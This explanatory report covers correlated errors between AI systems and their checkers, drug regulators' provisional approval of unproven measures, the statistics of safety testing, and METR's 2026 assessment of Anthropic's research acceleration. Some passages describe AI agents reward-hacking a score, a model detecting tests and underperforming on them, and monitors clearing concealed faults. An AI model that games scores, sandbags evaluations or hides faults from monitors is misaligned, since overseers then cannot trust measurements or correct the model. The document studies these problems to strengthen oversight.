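Shared training data is an obvious common cause of errors in an AI system and its checker. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing an underlying model had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it.

Kim and colleagues estimated the effect of shared components by comparing pairs of models. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models from the same company were 6.6 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer, and two with the same basic architecture were 7.6 points more likely. On Helm, the increase for two models from the same company was only 2.2 points. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

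Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models only with models of similar accuracy from other developers, and also found that the more accurate groups were more alike. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) reports that among AI agents in financial markets, two highly capable models from different companies made more closely correlated errors than two weak models from the same company. Using a second supplier would do little to reduce correlation caused by higher capability.

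Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite for computer programs. Stronger models' programs failed in more distinctive ways, perhaps because these models avoided the simple mistakes that weak ones share. The results may differ because a multiple-choice question offers only a few tempting wrong answers, while a program can go wrong in many ways. It is too early to assume that progress in AI will make checkers either more or less independent.

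Some faults may be harder for every checker to find, which would make difficulty a confounder. Suppose a tenth of faults are hard, and each of two checkers misses 82% of the hard ones and 2% of the rest, independently within each group. Each checker misses 10% of faults overall, but both miss the same 6.8%, which gives a correlation of 0.64 between their errors. Replacing one checker with another company's model would not help if that model also missed 82% of the hard faults. The replacement would need to be better at finding the hard faults in particular.

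Kohli tested this explanation by grouping the questions by how much people disagreed about them. Difficulty explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and at most about a third with finer groups and other sets of questions. This is good evidence that difficulty for people isn't the main cause, but some questions that are easy for people may be hard for AI.

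### Whether different models help, and what they cost

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports the most direct test with AI reviewers. A Claude model had written 30 pieces of code and text, which contained 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by the same model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

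The comparison doesn't show that the difference between the models caused the improvement. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper outside model did no better than the model that wrote the material. Some of the evidence is also weak, because Song discarded one set of reviews of uncertain origin and had no raw output for the rest of the same-model reviews.

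Choosing models from different companies is a crude way to get variety. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each developer, the panel's effective number of votes fell from 2.2 to 1.9, because the best judges tended to fail on the same questions. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to measure useful variety directly. They compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended requests. Two answers that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together. Pairs of models whose answers shared less structure were somewhat less likely to choose the same wrong answers on ten unrelated tests (average partial correlation −0.22).

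When groups of five models answered by majority vote, groups chosen for this kind of difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. Choosing models whose answers differed in meaning did not have the same benefit. The gain is modest, but a company could measure the differences before it had any record of the models' failures on its own tasks.

Giving the checker different evidence may be more effective. *VeriHarness* (2026) explains how a model can usefully check its own work by looking up a source or repeating a calculation to test a particular claim. This resembles combining medical tests that rely on different biological mechanisms. Errors can still go undetected if the model never examines the claim or the evidence can't settle it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies similar reasoning to safety research as a whole. It recommends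 favouring methods that are unlikely to fail in the same circumstances as the leading ones, though its analysis of which methods meet this criterion is exploratory.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that N independent versions of a program cost about N times as much as one, and that language models have made them much cheaper to produce. Running several checkers still costs money, and the returns diminish quickly. Five of Kohli's nine judges were worth 2.0 effective votes on average, and adding the other four raised this by only 0.2.

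Using checkers that make different errors also produces more false alarms. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly flags 5% of good work, and the company stops anything that either one flags. The company stops 7.4% of good work if their false alarms have a correlation of 0.5, and 9.8% if they are independent. People then have about a third more false alarms to look into and may start to dismiss them.

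A company can estimate the joint miss rate by planting known faults and counting how many get past both checkers. The choice of faults matters because the mistakes that Knight and Leveson's programmers shared were generally more obscure than the ones they made individually. Faults that are easy to invent may also be easy to catch, so the company should include real mistakes that an earlier pair of checkers missed.

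## Using an unproven measure provisionally and checking it afterwards

A company can plant faults and learn within weeks how many get past its checkers. Learning whether a measure predicts severe harm takes far longer, and companies and governments often have to decide before then. American drug regulators have dealt with this problem for more than thirty years by approving some drugs based on their effect on an unproven surrogate, on condition that the manufacturer then finds out whether patients benefit.

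### Accelerated approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced accelerated approval in 1992 for drugs that treat serious diseases with no good existing treatment. As *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* explains, a company has to show that its drug improves a surrogate that is "reasonably likely" to predict clinical benefit. Tumour shrinkage is a typical surrogate for cancer drugs. "Reasonably likely" has no numerical definition, but it requires a good biological argument and some supporting data, not proof of trial-level surrogacy. The evidence that a drug improves the surrogate can also be weak, because the trials are often small, rarely blinded and often lack a control group.

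In return, the company must run confirmatory trials after approval. If they show a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If they fail, or the company never finishes them, the FDA can withdraw the approval. Companies often give up an approval voluntarily, but a company that refuses can keep its approval for years. Makena, a drug against premature birth, failed its confirmatory trial in 2019 and stayed on the market until 2023. HealthDay (2024) reports that Congress has given the FDA more power to withdraw drugs quickly when companies don't meet their commitments.

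The requirement to run trials has been hard to enforce. Nearly half of the uses that gained accelerated approval between 1992 and 2020 had no completed confirmatory trial.

### The record for cancer drugs

In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed cancer drugs that the FDA gave accelerated approval from 2013 onwards. They counted each disease a drug treats as a separate use, and 46 uses had more than five years of follow-up. According to AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024), 43% of these had shown a clinical benefit, yet the FDA had converted 63% to regular approval. At least a fifth of the uses therefore gained regular approval without showing a clinical benefit. Cliff warned that the FDA gives up much of its leverage over a company when it converts an approval. According to HealthDay's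 *AACR*, companies or the FDA had withdrawn another 22% of the uses, and the remaining 15% were undecided after a median of 6.3 years.

*Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found similar results in a larger set of 102 confirmatory trials of drugs that gained accelerated approval between 1992 and 2022. A third of the trials showed a significant effect on overall survival. Some of the other drugs may still prolong life, since an effect can go undetected if too few patients die during the trial or if patients in the control group later take the drug. On a European scale of clinical benefit, 47% of the trials that could be scored rated high and 23% low.

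Drugs that prolonged survival took a median of 2.2 years to go from accelerated to full approval, compared with 3.7 years for the rest. Anyone who judged the accelerated approval programme by its first few years of confirmations would therefore have overrated it. A company that adopts an AI safety measure provisionally could make the same mistake if favourable results arrive before unfavourable ones.

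### Aducanumab

No confirmatory trial of Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab ever produced a result. The drug removes amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with the disease. Biogen stopped two large trials in 2019 because they looked unlikely to succeed. A later analysis suggested that a high dose had slightly slowed patients' decline in one trial but not in the other. About a third of the patients on that dose had developed brain swelling, usually without symptoms. None of the FDA's outside advisers voted that the trial results were good enough evidence of a benefit.

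The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help patients. It gave Biogen about nine years to confirm this. In 2022 Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, decided to cover the drug only for patients in clinical trials, and few people took it. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the confirmatory trial in 2024, and said its reasons were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

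Lecanemab, another drug that removes amyloid, received accelerated approval in January 2023 and regular approval six months later, after it modestly slowed decline in a trial of about 1,800 people. The FDA's decision to rely on amyloid therefore looks better than it did in 2021. But several earlier drugs against amyloid had failed, so we can't tell from lecanemab's success whether aducanumab worked.

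### When early use is worth the risk

The main argument for approving drugs early is that people with a fatal cancer may die before a confirmatory trial finishes, and the main objection is that patients may spend years taking a useless or harmful drug. A simple calculation shows how these risks compare.

Suppose a confirmatory trial takes three years and a drug has a 43% chance of working. If it works, each year of early use saves 100 lives. If it doesn't, 20 people die each year from side effects or because they missed an alternative treatment.

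```
expected gain per year of early use  =  0.43 × 100 − 0.57 × 20  =  31.6 lives
expected gain over three years       =  about 95 lives
```

Early approval is clearly worthwhile here if the FDA promptly withdraws a drug that proves useless. Each year of delay in withdrawal adds an expected 11.4 deaths, so a delay of just over eight years would cancel the gain. If a useless drug caused 100 deaths a year instead of 20, early approval would do more harm than good even with immediate withdrawal.

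The last case is the worrying one for AI, because the harm from wrongly trusting a safety measure could far outweigh the benefit of rightly trusting it. A company can reduce this risk by adding supervision as soon as an unproven measure gives a bad score, since a mistake then wastes only some time and money. It should not remove any supervision in response to a good score until there is evidence that the measure is valid.

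### Failures that nobody observes

Schultzberg describes a gap in the evidence that is much harder to notice than a missing confirmatory trial. A company that follows his ship, test or kill rule experiments only on changes that move the test score moderately, which in his customer-support example means between −3.0 and +2.9 points at a 10% risk limit. It releases changes that score above this range without an experiment, so it no longer learns their real outcomes. Schultzberg proves that the remaining experiments are compatible with any failure rate from 0 to 100% among those changes.

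He simulated a company that considers 150 changes in each period. Reward hacking begins in the seventh period, after which score gains beyond 2 points reduce the share of requests that the agent resolves. The company keeps releasing about 19 changes a period without experiments, and about six of these (31%) now fail to improve the outcome. A statistical alarm on the remaining experiments detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations, while in 4.7% it went off before reward hacking began.

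Schultzberg proposes picking some of these releases at random and running the experiment anyway. The release can go ahead while the audit runs, with a small share of users kept on the old version. In simulations where the company audited 40% of its releases, it detected the problem 96% of the time, typically after three and a half periods, or roughly 27 audits. The average number of harmful releases after the change fell from 59 to 23.

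The company could also have used the audits to keep updating its estimate of how the score relates to the outcome, without an alarm that stops releases. It would then have made 31 harmful releases, and 36% of its releases would have failed. Once reward hacking had set in, no rule based on the score alone could bring the risk below 21%, so adjusting the threshold would not have been enough.

The audits have to be random, because a company that examines only suspicious cases learns how often its suspicions are right but nothing about the cases it clears. Random audits can also correct a biased measure, as *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* proposes for medical trials that observe only a few real outcomes. Suppose an AI grader finds faults in 2.0% of all tasks. In a random sample, the grader finds faults in 2.2% of tasks and human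 experts find them in 3.0%. Adding this 0.8-point difference to the grader's overall 2.0% gives a corrected estimate of 2.8%.

### What a clean test result can establish

Audits and safety tests often find nothing wrong. How much this means depends on the number of cases. If a model produces no harmful output in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is

```
1 − 0.05^(1/n),     or roughly 3/n

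n = 520:      0.57%, about one in 174
n = 2,100:    0.14%, about one in 701
```

A model with a true failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. The bound for 520 trials still allows up to 5,700 harmful outputs per million similar requests.

Kaur calculates how many prompts a developer needs to support stronger claims. The table gives the number of prompts a model must pass without failing any. The last three rows compare an unsafe model, which fails at the rate in the column heading, with one that fails half as often.

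| Claim | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model with this failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| The odds that the model is the safer one have doubled | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| They have risen tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| They have risen a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

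The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts, which is enough for every claim in the first column, only one in the second and none in the others. The required strength of evidence depends on how bad a mistake would be. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, needs evidence of the strength in the hundredfold row.

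Comparing two models' failure rates takes more data than putting a bound on one model's rate. If an old model fails 1% of the time and a new one fails half as often, a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With the 520 prompts in AdvBench, the chance is only 23%.

These figures assume independent trials, but test writers often produce many prompts from the same template. If prompts come in families of ten and results within a family have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles to 1.1%. Developers also need to say what they counted. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so outsiders can't work out the failure rate per response, which is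 what matters to users.

The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known test sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to real users' requests. The test prompts may still resemble real attacks, but nobody has been able to check this because of a lack of public data.

The failure of a skilled attack is informative only if the attack would have succeeded against an unsafe model and not against a safe one. Suppose an attack works on 90% of unsafe models and 85% of safe ones. Five independent failures would cut the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of 7.6. If the attack worked on only 10% of safe models, a single failure would cut them by a factor of 9. Kaur recommends trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability to learn how often it works on unsafe models. A model that detects tests and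 underperforms on them would still make the result look more reassuring than it is.

### A procedure for AI

Suppose a company wants to release AI agents' work without human review whenever a monitoring model gives it a low suspicion score. Nobody has shown that the score predicts serious damage, so the company adopts the rule provisionally.

The company should first write down what it expects the score to predict, for example that experts who closely examine the cleared work will find a concealed fault in at most 1 task in 200. Kaur recommends registering the kinds of harm, the sampling method and the decision criteria in advance, so that nobody can redefine success later. The company should also record which agents and safeguards the rule covers, because a change in what happens after the measurement can make a good surrogate unreliable, as better treatments did in colorectal cancer.

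Each month, the company has experts examine 600 randomly chosen tasks that the monitor has cleared. At the permitted rate of 1 fault in 200 tasks, they would find three faults on average. The company could commit to restoring human review if they find seven or more. That would happen in about 3% of months if the true rate were 1 in 200, and in about 95% of months if it were 1 in 50. At the permitted rate, the chance of a false alarm over a year is about one in three, but a false alarm only leads to some unnecessary review.

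Six hundred tasks are far too few to reveal a fault that occurs once in a million, so the company also needs a record of incidents and near misses, including the suspicion score the work had beforehand. These scores need to be compared with the scores for all work. If 80% of all work gets a low score, a score that has no connection with near misses would be expected to be low in 24 out of 30 of them, and finding that number would mean the score is useless rather than misleading.

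The number of near misses is harder to interpret, because it depends on people's willingness to report them. If staff go from reporting a fifth of near misses to three-fifths, the count triples even though nothing has become more dangerous. Publishing near misses can make reporting normal. In August 2026, the evaluator METR (2026) described two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public AI models, and others tried to reach internal data through a part of METR's system that it had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

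Finally, the company needs an expiry date and other conditions for dropping the measure. Aducanumab's nine-year deadline was so distant that the drug was discontinued before anyone knew whether it helped patients. It would be better for permission to rely on the score to lapse after, say, a year unless the audits supported it. The company should also drop the measure if it stops registering change. Benzinga (2026) reports that Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests of AI research ability had begun to "saturate" by August 2026, so they no longer captured further improvement. Anthropic responded by lowering its confidence in its assessment.

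### METR's assessment at Anthropic

A company that runs all these checks itself also decides what to count and what to publish. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 is a good test of what outsiders can add. The measure was how much AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, which matters because very rapid progress could produce dangerous systems before anyone has learned to control them.

In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models at the time posed very little risk of automating research. METR found that the staff survey behind the argument was too small and coarse to show much, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests. An outsider can find that a company's conclusion is right but its reasons are inadequate, which matters because the same reasons may not hold for the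 next model.

Anthropic had defined a threshold in advance. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the company would cross it when its models improved twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI was a plausible reason. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speed-up of its research below a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called a factor above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

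The larger study is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time evaluators worked on it for eleven weeks and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

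| Estimate | Rate of improvement compared with before |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, from Anthropic's capability index | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so the result may not hold for messier work.

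Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Unlike most safety claims, the threshold was specific enough for outsiders to argue about, but a range of 1.1 to 2.9 is too wide to show whether the true figure has reached 2. A company could avoid this dispute by deciding beforehand whether to compare its best estimate or the top of the range with the threshold.

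Readers cannot check METR's judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, to say whether its findings depended on them, and to publish its main conclusions about risk freely. These rights prevent a company from quietly turning a critical report into a favourable one, but other scientists still can't examine the same data and reach a different conclusion. That is a serious loss here because METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

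Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that outside evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, because otherwise nobody can tell a rigorous evaluator from an overly friendly one. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says, however, that some of the information is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious people, so the company prefers to show it to a few trusted outsiders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the study at all, but suggests that Congress demand the full version. A second evaluator with the same access could also repeat the analysis without making the data public.

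Even full publication would leave the link between the pace of research and harm untested. METR examined whether Anthropic had measured its pace of research correctly and whether that pace had crossed a threshold. Nobody has data on how much doubling that pace raises the chance of a catastrophe.
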